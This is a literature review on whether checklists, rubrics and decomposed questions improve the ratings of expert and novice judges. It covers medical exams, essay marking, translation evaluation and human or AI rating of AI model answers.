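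People still often cite the study by Hodges and colleagues as if it showed that checklists hinder expert examiners, because that sounds like the claim that checklists penalise expert candidates. Mahmoud, for example, makes both claims, arguing that checklists also take away expert examiners' opportunity to judge the performance as a whole. The two claims are plausibly linked. An examiner needs to know some psychiatry to see that eight questions were enough, and one who doesn't might prefer the thorough student even when giving an overall rating. The checklist would then keep expert examiners from using knowledge that novices lack. To test this, Hodges and colleagues would have needed novice examiners as well.

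Candidates' expectations may also affect their scores. Mahmoud describes an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which students did better on the measure they expected, whether checklist or overall rating, and worse on the other. Those who expected a checklist asked many closed questions to gather information. A physician who has not sat an examination for years may not think to collect points.

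Later studies have mostly not found the same pattern. Wood and Pugh analysed the scores of first- to fourth-year internal medicine residents at 27 stations. At just one station, overall ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not, while at 13 stations both rose equally. But the study did not include practising physicians, who are probably the most likely to skip steps. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, a study of simulated emergencies in children, also found that scores on both forms rose slightly with training.

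A Danish study, *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013), covered a wider range of skill. In it, 45 physicians made ultrasound recordings of the same healthy man's heart, and one expert scored the recordings without knowing who had made them.

| Median score (range) | 15 interns | 15 cardiology residents | 15 consultants |
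|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, 1 to 5 | 1 (1–3) | 4 (2–4) | 4 (3–5) |
| Checklist total, 0 to 440 | 110 (58–200) | 264 (179–331) | 307 (109–390) |

Both scores distinguished all three groups, and they correlated about equally with the physicians' level (0.76 for the overall rating and 0.74 for the checklist). The consultants typically finished in 17 minutes and the interns in 35, so the consultants did not lose points by working efficiently.

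This "checklist" differed from the one in the psychiatry stations, however. The expert graded several features of each image from 1 to 5, with 0 for anything missing, so it was a rubric in the sense used here and rewarded quality as well as completeness. The physicians could also check a list of the required images while they worked, so the consultants knew what to include. Homer, Fuller and colleagues report in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* that OSCE checklists in general have moved away from yes-or-no items towards key features, grouped items and different weights. Criticism of the old format may not apply to the new ones.

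The Danish study also shows that the way points are added up can inflate agreement. A second expert scored ten of the recordings, and the two experts' agreement was 0.95 for the checklist total, but only 0.66 for the average checklist score and 0.61 for the overall rating. The total may have looked so reliable because it depended largely on how many images a physician had recorded, which two experts can hardly disagree about.

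### When one examiner fills in both forms

Ilgen and colleagues' review covers 1,819 trainees, most of whom performed technical procedures such as surgery or endoscopy. The average reliabilities were as follows.

| | Checklist | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

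Examiners agreed with each other about equally well using either form, so these studies give little support to the common belief that checklists are much more objective than overall ratings. The figure of 0.92 may not be evidence in favor of overall ratings either, because an examiner who forms one impression and marks all six scales to match it will give very consistent scores without having assessed six different things.

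Detailed scoring schemes and overall ratings usually distinguished trainees at different levels about equally well. When they differed, the overall rating usually did better. Scores on the two forms had an average correlation of 0.76, but in 39 of the 45 studies the same examiner completed both, so one score could easily have influenced the other.

The examiners were mostly physicians, whom researchers had chosen for their knowledge of the procedure. Ilgen and colleagues suggest that checklists are especially easy to use for raters who know less about the task, but their review does not compare novice and expert examiners. Based on the review, a medical school's specialists will probably agree with one another about equally well using either form, but it doesn't show whether an AI company's lay raters would.

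Two recent studies of medical students suggest that the station matters more than the scoring form. In Mahmoud's study, physicians scored 71 students in three groups, each student at three stations, using both a checklist and ratings of four broad areas. The two scores correlated at 0.86. Within each group, the alphas of the two methods differed by less than 0.04, but across groups they ranged from about 0.43 to 0.80.

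*Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) compared the two methods across 20 stations with 93 students. Checklist scores accounted for 87% of the variation in overall ratings at one station and only 35% at another. The station with the lowest figure had an average score of 98%. When nearly everyone gets full marks, small differences between students are mostly noise, so a low correlation there is weak evidence about the forms. Neither study varied the examiners' expertise.

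### Essay markers with and without experience

Some research on essay marking varies both the scoring method and the raters' experience, so it comes closer to the design needed to test for an expertise reversal. According to Walland and Benton's *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (2026), English exam boards commonly have a single examiner score each essay analytically, or criterion by criterion. The alternative is a holistic scale, on which the examiner gives one mark for the whole essay.

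In *Do ESL Essay Raters' Evaluation Criteria Change With Experience?*, Barkaoui (2010) had 31 experienced and 29 novice raters judge essays by English learners. A 2011 article by Barkaoui examined how marking method and experience affected the scores. "Experience" here mainly means practice at rating, so a novice may know English well.

Researchers in this field often analyse marks with a Rasch model, which separates a rater's severity from the quality of the essays:

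ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − C − Dₖ.

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives mark k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the mark below it. B is the quality of the essay, C is the severity of the rater, and Dₖ is the difficulty of reaching mark k. If one rater is one unit more severe than another, the odds of the higher mark are about 2.7 times lower. The model also measures how self-consistent raters are. Raters "misfit" if their marks are more erratic than their usual severity and the quality of the essays would predict. An exam board can add marks to correct for severity, but not to correct for erratic marking.

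| Barkaoui's 2011 results | Novice raters | Experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with other raters | 20% | 26% |
| Severity | More lenient | Stricter |
| Self-consistency | More misfit | Less misfit; 62% within the acceptable range |

Experienced raters agreed somewhat more with each other and were somewhat more consistent in their own marking, but even they gave the same mark only about a quarter of the time. The essays had no known correct marks, so the stricter raters weren't necessarily more accurate.

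These rows show the effect of experience, not of the scoring method. Barkaoui's other 2010 article, *Variability in ESL Essay Rating Processes*, reports that the type of scale had a larger effect on novices than on experienced raters. Experienced raters may apply their own firm idea of a good essay whichever scale they are given. This would limit how much a scoring scheme could help or harm them, which fits an effect that shrinks with experience better than one that reverses. But the larger effect on novices could make their scores more or less accurate.

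A detailed scheme does not always increase agreement. In *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* (Barkaoui, 2007), four English teachers in Tunisia rated 24 essays with a holistic scale and then with one that had several criteria. They agreed more when they used the holistic scale. Separate criteria give raters more opportunities to disagree about what each one means. Four teachers are too few to show how general this result is, and they all used the holistic scale first.

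Another small experiment had two professors of language testing and two English teachers rate 20 essays with both a yes-or-no scale and a scale that described levels for each criterion. The simpler yes-or-no scale brought the raters in each pair closer together in severity, and had a larger effect on the teachers. The difference in severity, relative to measurement error, fell from 5.91 to 2.37 for the teachers and from 2.07 to 1.02 for the professors. One teacher distrusted the yes-or-no scale and thought it left things out, but the professors saw at once that both scales covered the same criteria. With two people in each group, the figures may reflect individual habits, and they concern the professors' expertise in testing rather than in English.

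A larger study of university coursework found that grading reliability depended on assessors' experience rather than the type of scoring scheme. Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, collected marks for bioscience essays over four years. Assessors used holistic grade descriptions for 212 essays and analytic ones for 62, and two assessors marked each essay. Every assessor gave both a holistic and an analytic score. The two scores did not differ significantly at any level of experience, but experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade.

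This is evidence against a large reversal, though weaker than the title suggests. An assessor who has just given an essay 65 overall is unlikely to give it criterion scores that add up to 50, so the two scores were not independent. The final grade is also a poor gold label if experienced assessors had more influence on it. Two methods can also produce the same average score even if one ranks the essays more accurately.

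### Judging in pairs without criteria

Jones and Alcock (2013), in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, tested whether novices need criteria to judge well. In their study, 194 first-year mathematics students took a written test of their understanding of calculus. The students then compared one another's answers two at a time, deciding only which was better.

This method is called comparative judgement. A statistical model turns the choices into a score for every answer, typically with the same formula developers use to train a reward model. A rater's strictness doesn't affect the scores, because every rater has to choose one answer.

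Jones and Alcock randomly divided the students into two groups, whose results agreed closely. The students' assessments also had high validity when compared with expert and novice assessments and with marks from other tests. Reliabilities in this and similar studies range from 0.79 to 0.95. These figures describe the combined judgements of many people, so they don't show that any single student was a reliable rater. The students had also just taken a course in the subject, so they weren't complete novices.

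The comparison itself seems to have helped. Jones and Wheadon (2015) report that school pupils who assessed each other's work without criteria also produced acceptable results by comparative judgement, but their reliability and validity were poor when they judged each piece on its own. A pupil has no firm idea of what deserves six out of ten, and the second piece of work provides a standard. An experienced examiner already remembers such a standard and may therefore gain less from comparing pairs.

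The two results show that judging work without criteria can be a very different task for novices depending on whether they have other work to compare it with. They do not show that criteria are useless to novices. The researchers compared judging pairs with judging single pieces, both without criteria, and did not test whether a good rubric would have worked better still. They also did not give experts a rubric and then take it away.

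### What changes with a rater's experience

With enough training, inexperienced raters can often match experienced ones on straightforward work. Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006) gave the normal training to 57 markers, including graduates, trainee teachers, teachers and experienced markers, and had them all mark the work of the same 98 students. Teaching experience made no meaningful difference for most questions, but people who had never taught were slightly less reliable on the writing tasks and the Shakespeare reading tasks. Royal-Dawson and Baird propose choosing markers by question type, so that a school could reserve its teachers for work that needs interpretation.

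*A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (2016) supports the same conclusion. Scores from 14 newly trained raters were about as reliable and valid as those from 16 very experienced raters. But the 14 had first passed an accuracy test, so the result reflects selection as well as training. A company that wants to replace experts with trained novices would need a similar test, with gold labels good enough to decide who passes.

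Severity seems harder to train than accuracy. In *Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment*, training brought raters' scores closer to established reference scores but hardly changed how severely they marked. With further experience, their agreement with the reference scores kept improving, but their scoring patterns changed little. The novices' leniency in Barkaoui's study may therefore come partly from differences in background, such as years of teaching, rather than from a lack of practice at marking.

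The same study found that the better raters looked at benchmark responses, which are examples with known scores, more often than the weaker ones and took longer to decide. This is evidence against the idea that structure merely hinders skilled raters. But these raters could choose when to look at the examples, whereas a compulsory checklist would make them go through every point each time. It is also unclear whether checking the examples made them better raters or whether careful people both check more and rate better.

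Experience can change how raters think without changing their scores. Govaerts and colleagues (2011), in *Workplace-based assessment*, asked experienced and inexperienced raters to think aloud while they judged trainees' performance with patients. The experienced raters paid more attention to the particular situation, interpreted more of what they saw and gave fewer literal descriptions, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. A checklist that records only whether a trainee did something cannot record those interpretations. If they contain useful information, examiners could keep it by adding a comment or an overall rating to the checklist. In Regehr's study, combining an overall rating with a checklist did not make the surgeons' ratings worse.

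## Do rubrics improve ratings of AI answers by experts and by non-experts?

Most research on examiners leaves out people without expertise. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (Mallinar, Faranesh and colleagues, 2025) had both experts and non-experts rate AI answers to health questions using two kinds of rubric. This Google study therefore covers all four combinations of rater and rubric, but it measured how much raters agreed, not how often they were right.

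### From one broad question to many narrow ones

The answers were about metabolic health, which includes diabetes, heart disease and obesity, and they drew on users' data, such as blood tests and wearable device readings. Raters usually score such answers on a few broad questions with five-point scales. Suppose one question is how well an answer uses the person's health data. If the answer ignores a high blood sugar reading but uses everything else, one rater might reasonably give it a 3 and another a 4.

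The researchers replaced each broad question with many narrow yes-or-no questions. For the example above, these might include "Does the answer mention the high blood sugar reading?" and "Does it consider the user's resting heart rate?" (The wording is invented.) The full list was so long that people needed far too much time to complete it.

The researchers therefore made an adaptive version, which *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes for a general audience. For each item on the list, Google's AI model Gemini uses the user's question and the answer to classify the item as relevant or irrelevant. Raters see only the items classified as relevant. For a question about sleep, for example, Gemini might remove the items on cholesterol. Its classifications matched the majority verdict of three medical experts 77% of the time. Agreement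 between raters improved about as much with Gemini's selection as with the experts'.

Agreement was higher among both experts and non-experts when they used adaptive yes-or-no items instead of five-point scales, and both groups took about half as long. The abstract doesn't report which group's agreement rose more, so it doesn't show whether the benefit shrinks with expertise or stays the same. Because the five-point scales were also a rubric, the study compares a coarse rubric with a fine one and can't show how either compares with an overall rating.

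### Why agreement could rise without better ratings

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. One common form is

ICC = A / (A + R + E),

where A is the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers, R is the variance that comes from some raters being stricter than others, and E is the remaining variance. If A is 6, R is 1 and E is 3, the ICC is 0.6. The correct score appears nowhere in the formula.

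Asking more questions can raise agreement by itself. If two raters' marks correlate at 0.4 on a single item, their average marks over ten such items correlate at about 0.87, provided the items measure the same thing and the raters' errors are independent. This comes from the same formula that gives Cronbach's alpha for several examination stations. The raters judge each item no better, but their errors partly cancel out in the average. This helps a developer who uses the average, but a longer set of five-point questions would help in the same way.

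Leaving an item out of a rubric can also raise agreement. If only one of two physicians notices that a herbal remedy interacts dangerously with an antidepressant, they disagree on a broad question about safety. But they give the same wrong score if the rubric has no item about drug interactions, either because Gemini removed it or because nobody wrote one. In the study's data, the expert's loss of accuracy would then look like an improvement.

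One experiment in the study comes closer to testing accuracy. The researchers had a model answer health questions about 141 people with conditions such as diabetes. The model answered twice for each person, first with all their data, then with key measurements removed and an instruction not to use personal data. A good rubric should give the second answer a lower score. The second answer consistently scored lower on the yes-or-no items, but the difference was smaller and less consistent on the five-point scales. However, an AI did this scoring, so the result doesn't show that people would notice the difference. And if many items check whether an answer uses particular data, the second answer will lose points even where its advice is just as good.

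### Simpler definitions for novices

A developer might also give each group a rubric written for its level. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues compared ratings of short arguments from online debates in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024). Three experts in computational argumentation had rated 320 arguments for an earlier study, on 15 qualities such as clarity and credibility. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues then recruited 108 undergraduates to rate the same arguments using simplified definitions. For one quality, the experts judged whether each premise was "worthy of being believed", while the students judged whether the reasons "could be true".

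The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.40 among the experts and 0.37 among the students. The students agreed with each other more than the experts did on 10 of the 15 qualities, with the largest gap on whether the language was appropriate (0.39 for students, 0.17 for experts). Agreement between experts and students was only 0.25. The members of each group seem to have partly shared a standard that differed from the other group's.

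Expertise and wording changed together, so the comparison can't show whether simple definitions brought novices up to the level of experts. The students might have agreed just as well with the original definitions, and the experts might have agreed better with the simple ones. Selecting for agreement also raised both figures. The earlier study chose its three experts from a pool of seven because they agreed in a pilot. For 163 arguments with more than three student ratings, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most.

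The researchers ran the missing combinations with AI models. GPT-3.5 agreed more with the group whose definitions it received, while Google's PaLM 2 usually agreed more with the experts with either set. If people react to wording as GPT-3.5 did, some of the gap between experts and students comes from the definitions rather than the raters' knowledge.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared three experts with crowd workers, people recruited online for small paid tasks. Both groups used the same criteria, rating scale and questions, so any difference between them cannot come from the rubric's wording. But since everyone had the rubric, the comparison shows the effect of expertise, not of the rubric.

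### What translation research found about crowds and professionals

Researchers who evaluate machine translation faced the same choice some years earlier. They had relied on crowd workers to give each translation a single score. As the systems improved, some researchers concluded from these scores that machines had caught up with human translators.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested whether the raters or the method were to blame. Some raters used a plain scale from 0 to 6. Others used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the rater marks every error and gives it a category, such as grammar or mistranslation, and a severity. A formula then adds up the penalties, with 5 points for most major errors, 1 for most minor ones and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. The study covered ten sets of translations from English to German and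 ten from Chinese to English. People produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest.

*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) later compared both kinds of scheme on passages from novels and other literature, with four language students and four professional translators. The researchers measured how often raters preferred the published human translation to AI translations. The table shows which combinations each study tested.

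| Raters | Plain scale | Detailed error scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, 2021 | Human translations ranked 1st, 2nd and 5th (German); 2nd and 7th (English) | Not run |
| Professionals, 2021 | 1st, 2nd and 3rd; 1st and 2nd | 1st, 2nd and 3rd; 1st and 2nd |
| Students, 2024 | Preferred the human translation 42% of the time | 42% |
| Professionals, 2024 | 94.4% | Not run |

If we assume that the human translations really were better, expertise made a large difference in both studies and the detailed scheme made almost none. With either method, professionals ranked the human translations first, while students usually did not. This is evidence against the idea that a detailed scheme can replace expertise. There is also no sign that the scheme hindered professionals, at least in ranking whole systems.

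For one of the German translations, linguists paraphrased an existing translation as freely as they could while keeping its meaning. Crowd workers ranked it below two machine translations, apparently because they preferred literal wording, but professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MQM protects free translations because raters have to point to an actual error before deducting points. That requirement might help crowd workers even more than professionals, but no crowd workers used MQM in the study.

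The professionals' scores for individual passages differed much more between the two methods, with a correlation of only about 0.5. Training a reward model requires good scores for individual answers, so this difference matters more to AI oversight than the matching ranks do. The study can't show which method was more accurate on individual passages, because the researchers treated the MQM scores as the gold label. The scores also came from two separate groups of six professionals, so some of the difference may be due to the raters rather than the methods.

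The 2024 figures have their own weaknesses. The main ratings came from one student per language pair. The professionals rated only the strongest translations, while the students rated all of them. Professional translators may also share the tastes of the published translators whose work served as the standard. Still, the students' results show that agreement between raters can reveal little about their accuracy. Where Zhang and colleagues had a second student-level rater, the two raters agreed with each other equally well using the plain scale and using MQM (both 0.49), yet the students usually failed to prefer the human translation.

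A different structure helped the students more. When they saw four or five translations side by side and picked the best and the worst, they preferred the human one 81.1% of the time. They used this method only on a sample of strong translations, so the comparison with 42% is not exact. The result still fits the finding that school pupils judge one another's work better when they compare two pieces than when they judge one at a time.

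### A lighter scheme for raters with less training

MQM requires raters with special training, who can cost twice as much as other translators. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tried a lighter version, in which raters mark each error as major or minor, without naming its category, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. Eight bilingual speakers used the lighter version, as did ten translators in a second run, while ten professionals with MQM experience used MQM. All of them judged English-to-German translations by 12 machine systems and one human.

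The researchers compared the results with an earlier, high-quality set of MQM ratings. Both methods ordered 74 of the 78 pairs of systems as the earlier ratings did, so less specialised raters using the lighter scheme ranked the systems as well as specialists using MQM. A typical rater took 34 seconds per passage with the lighter scheme and 49 with MQM. But the specialists never used the lighter scheme and the others never used MQM, so either the scheme or the raters could explain these results. The lighter scheme may be what makes ratings by non-experts possible, but *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) therefore treats this as a claim, not an established finding.

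Kocmi and colleagues also planted errors by replacing part of some translations with random words, which tests accuracy and not just agreement.

| | Lighter scheme, bilingual speakers or translators | MQM, specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the damaged version a worse score | 86% | 78% |
| Marked the planted error | 56% | 76% |

The specialists found the error more often, but the other raters more often gave scores that reflected the damage, possibly because the lighter scheme let them lower the overall score without marking every fault. When the researchers instead calculated scores from the marked errors, the results matched the earlier MQM ratings less well. Looking for errors and then giving an overall rating therefore worked better than calculating the score from the errors with a formula, much as the surgeons' overall ratings added information to their checklists.

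The choice of raters can matter as much as the rubric. Two groups of MQM specialists marked errors in the same passages. One group averaged 0.53 errors per passage and the other 3.37. A developer who changes the rubric and the supplier of raters at the same time could easily credit the wrong change.

### Experts can disagree about yes-or-no items

Experts can disagree even on narrow questions. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations for testing AI models, includes 34 criteria that physicians have marked as met or not met for thousands of AI answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. Two or more physicians had judged each pair of answer and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs.

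That is more disagreement than it may seem, because the physicians marked 77% of items as met. Two people who each marked 77% of items as met at random would disagree on about 35% of them (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). By this rough calculation, the physicians' knowledge and the written criteria together removed only a little over a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

Clearer criteria alone would probably not help much. The criterion being applied explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained just 2.4% of the variation in their marks. Most of the variation was specific to the case. Physicians usually agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between.

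When a user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high as when there was no such uncertainty. Uncertainty in medical knowledge itself had no measurable effect. Perhaps physicians know how to judge an answer to a question that medicine has not settled, but fill in a patient's missing details differently. If so, more detailed test questions might raise agreement more than better rubrics would, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

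All these physicians were experts, and all used the criteria. They still disagreed substantially, but the data don't show whether they would have agreed more or less without the criteria.

People reached much higher agreement on rubric items for AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two groups independently check 2,458 items against research reports and records of coding work. One item required that the agent not reveal its hidden instructions to the user. In the paper's example, the agent rightly refused to paste a secret key into the chat, but explained its refusal by naming the hidden rule. A rater relying on an impression that the agent behaved safely would miss this, but the item directs the rater to check for it.

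The two groups gave the same mark for 90.4% of items. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.81. The researchers removed about 6% of the items as ambiguous or impossible to check, hired only teams that scored above 90% in a trial, and gave those teams more training. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, notes that novices' ratings usually vary more at first but become more consistent with feedback and well-chosen examples. The 90.4% agreement therefore reflects selected items and practised raters as well as the yes-or-no format.

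Without a rubric, agreement on research reports can be much lower. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts chose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and kappa was 0.43. Kappa ranged from 0.50 for law and regulation to 0.35 for the arts.

The gap between 0.81 and 0.43 doesn't measure the effect of adding a rubric, because the raters, the reports and especially the questions differed. Checking whether a report includes a certain date is easier than deciding which of two reports is better. Two people can also agree on every item in a rubric and still prefer different reports.

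### Who writes the rubric and who applies it

A rubric can pass knowledge from the person who writes it to the person who uses it. A lay rater given the item "the dose is safe" learns that doses matter but still can't judge them. If a physician instead writes, "The answer tells healthy adults not to take more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours," anyone who reads carefully can check an answer against it, because the physician has supplied the medical knowledge.

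The specific item fits only questions about paracetamol for healthy adults, so an answer can satisfy it and still be dangerous for a user who mentions liver disease. The broad item covers that user too, but only if the rater knows why liver disease matters. A lay rater therefore needs specific items, while a physician may do better with broad ones, which leave room for cases the rubric writer didn't foresee.

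Experiments on AI judges show how much it matters who writes the rubric. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers in which the worse one often looked better, for example because it was longer or more neatly formatted. AI models tried to pick the answer that people had preferred, with no rubric, a rubric the same model had written, or one written by human annotators. All the rubrics had yes-or-no items. The annotators saw only the user's request when they wrote theirs, so they could not tailor the items to a particular answer.

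| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human-written rubrics helped every judge far more than rubrics the judges wrote themselves. With a human rubric, GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro without one. Judges that did better unaided gained somewhat less (25 points for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 33 for GPT-4o-mini), which suggests that rubrics help stronger judges less but still help them. However, these judges were models, and the researchers had chosen pairs of answers on which impressions are misleading. People might gain less, especially on ordinary pairs.

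One request in *RubricBench* was for the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, with no interest rate given. The human rubric gave credit for asking for the rate, but the AI's rubric gave credit for a correct calculation, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. Raters using a rubric like that will still reach the wrong verdict even if every item is easy to check and they check each one correctly.

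People can interpret even a well-designed rubric differently. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* compared labels from an outsider with those from a colleague who had developed the rubrics with the communities concerned. The two agreed on only 64% of labels for pictures of guide canes, and the paper attributes many of the disagreements to unclear wording. An expert who tests a rubric by applying it alone may therefore never notice that other people read it differently.

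Whether having experts write rubrics for others is worth it depends on how often each rubric is used. Suppose a physician needs an hour to write specific items for one question and six minutes to judge one answer directly. The rubric saves the physician time only after the tenth answer to that question. A developer who compares many models on a fixed set of questions will soon pass that point. If each question comes from a different user and receives only a few answers, the developer may never reach it. Criteria that apply to many conversations, like the 34 in HealthBench, don't have to be rewritten for each question, but they are often so broad that a physician still has to apply them.

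Some projects divide a rubric's items among different people. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates AI models in Russian, crowd workers score some of the subjective criteria, and panels of experts score those that require specialised knowledge. *Exposía* (2026), a collection of students' research proposals and peer reviews, sorts its criteria by how much expertise each one requires and reports agreement separately for each level. To find out which items lay raters can safely score, though, a developer would need to compare lay raters' marks on each item with those of experts who had checked the answer independently.

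## Does splitting a judgement into smaller questions help, and whom?

Dividing a rubric's items among different raters works only if the answers to small questions combine into a good judgement of the whole. Psychologists first tested this with numerical estimates, where they could measure each answer's error against the true value.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half estimated the total directly. The others estimated its parts, such as the share of people who smoked cigarettes, how many they smoked a day, and how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco makes. The total was then calculated from these estimates.

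The researchers divided the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was exact, and 2 means it was half or double the true value. The table shows the median ratio in each group of about 25 students. Two or three pairs of groups answered each question.

| Question, easiest first | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
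| High school dropouts in a year | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film used | 21.1, 10.2, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 103.2, 18.0, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 831.3, 351.0 | 147.8, 184.7 |

Splitting the question did worse in only one of the 13 comparisons, and it generally helped most on the questions that students found hardest. The number of postcards was 66.5 million, which is hard for anyone to guess and hard to recognise as right or wrong. One of the researchers later admitted that the paper had originally printed "billion" instead of "million", and that other papers had repeated the figure without questioning it.

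### How errors cancel or compound

The students who split the dropout question estimated four parts and multiplied them. The values below are invented, but those in the second column multiply to roughly the true answer of 2.69 million.

| Part | Accurate values | Errors that cancel | Errors that compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population | 200 million | 250 million | 240 million |
| Share of them in education | 30% | 24% | 36% |
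| Share of those in high school | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of those who dropped out | 18% | 15% | 21.6% |
| Dropouts | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | 5.6 million |

In the last two columns, every part is wrong by roughly a fifth. The errors cancel when two parts are too high and two are too low, but when all four are too high, the answer is about double the true value, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 2.07.

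Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to say when splitting should help. Suppose there are k parts, the typical error in the logarithm of each part is s, and the correlation between the errors in any two parts is ρ. If people are not too high or too low on average, the typical error in the logarithm of the answer is

s × √(k + k(k − 1)ρ).

If four parts each have a typical error of s and their errors are unrelated, the combined error is 2s. Splitting a question this way therefore helps only if the error in a direct estimate would be more than twice the error in a typical part. The combined error rises to about 3.2s if the correlation between the errors is 0.5, and to 4s if the errors always go the same way. The review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

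Errors compound less under other ways of combining the parts. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students estimated the probability that their answers to 32 general knowledge questions were right, either directly or by giving conditional probabilities that a formula then combined. Someone using this method on a tax memo might give a 70% chance that its main citation is valid, a 90% chance that the memo is sound if the citation is valid, and a 20% chance that it is sound if the citation is not. The overall probability that the memo is sound is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Because this is a weighted average, mistakes in the parts multiply each other less freely than in the dropout example. The combined judgements were more accurate than direct ones and more consistent when students repeated the test. The paper attributes this to fewer random errors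 and fewer overly extreme probabilities.

### When splitting makes an estimate worse

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that splitting a question helps only when the answer is a very large number and people are very unsure of it. They first reanalysed a 1988 study by MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. Splitting reduced the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 on six questions that had answers of more than seven digits and widely scattered guesses. It increased the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3 on five questions with smaller answers and closer agreement.

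MacGregor and Armstrong then gave ten new questions to 280 people who had answered a university newspaper advertisement. They randomly assigned people to estimate each answer directly or to estimate its parts. Splitting improved accuracy on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions. For example, the error ratio for annual car accidents fell from 93 to 1.9. But splitting made estimates worse on three of the four questions with small answers.

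The evidence of harm comes largely from one of those questions, the number of Argentines who move to the US each year. It was the only question on which splitting did significant harm, raising the error ratio from 4.9 to 46.8. People had to start from the population of the US, which they typically got wrong by a factor of two, and MacGregor and Armstrong found that the parts were no easier to estimate than the total. Splitting helped significantly on another question with a small answer, the circumference of a 50-cent coin. Whether the parts are easier to estimate than the whole therefore seems to matter more than the number of digits in the answer.

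These experiments compared hard questions with easy ones, not experts with novices, but they suggest how subject knowledge might matter. An economist who remembers US tobacco production can only lose accuracy by multiplying several guesses. A doctor who knows how much people smoke, but has never seen a production figure, could gain a lot from splitting the question. We should therefore expect splitting to hinder experts who know the answer to the whole question, but not those who know only the parts. A tax lawyer who sees at once that a memo relies on a repealed law is like the economist, while one who faces an unfamiliar 60-page memo is like the doctor.

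Splitting also lowered people's confidence. Those who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and those who estimated parts expected 32.6%. The actual figures were 10.9% and 9.0%, so both groups were badly overconfident. Weighting ratings by confidence could therefore give less weight to ratings made in parts, even where they were better.

### Who should choose the smaller questions?

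Researchers wrote the smaller questions in most of these experiments. Armstrong and colleagues found that 11 students who split two problems themselves did slightly worse than 11 who received a ready-made split, but the difference was not significant.

Knowing the parts of a judgement isn't enough if people don't know how to combine them. In *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984) gave college students problems that require combining evidence about a case with how common something is in general. Working out how likely a patient with a positive test is to have a rare disease is a problem of this kind. Students who first listed the relevant factors did no better than students without help. A step-by-step procedure helped on one of two problems. A tutorial on the reasoning worked best, but only 42% of answers to one problem and 31% to the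 other were close to correct. Many students also made arithmetic errors, which software could prevent.

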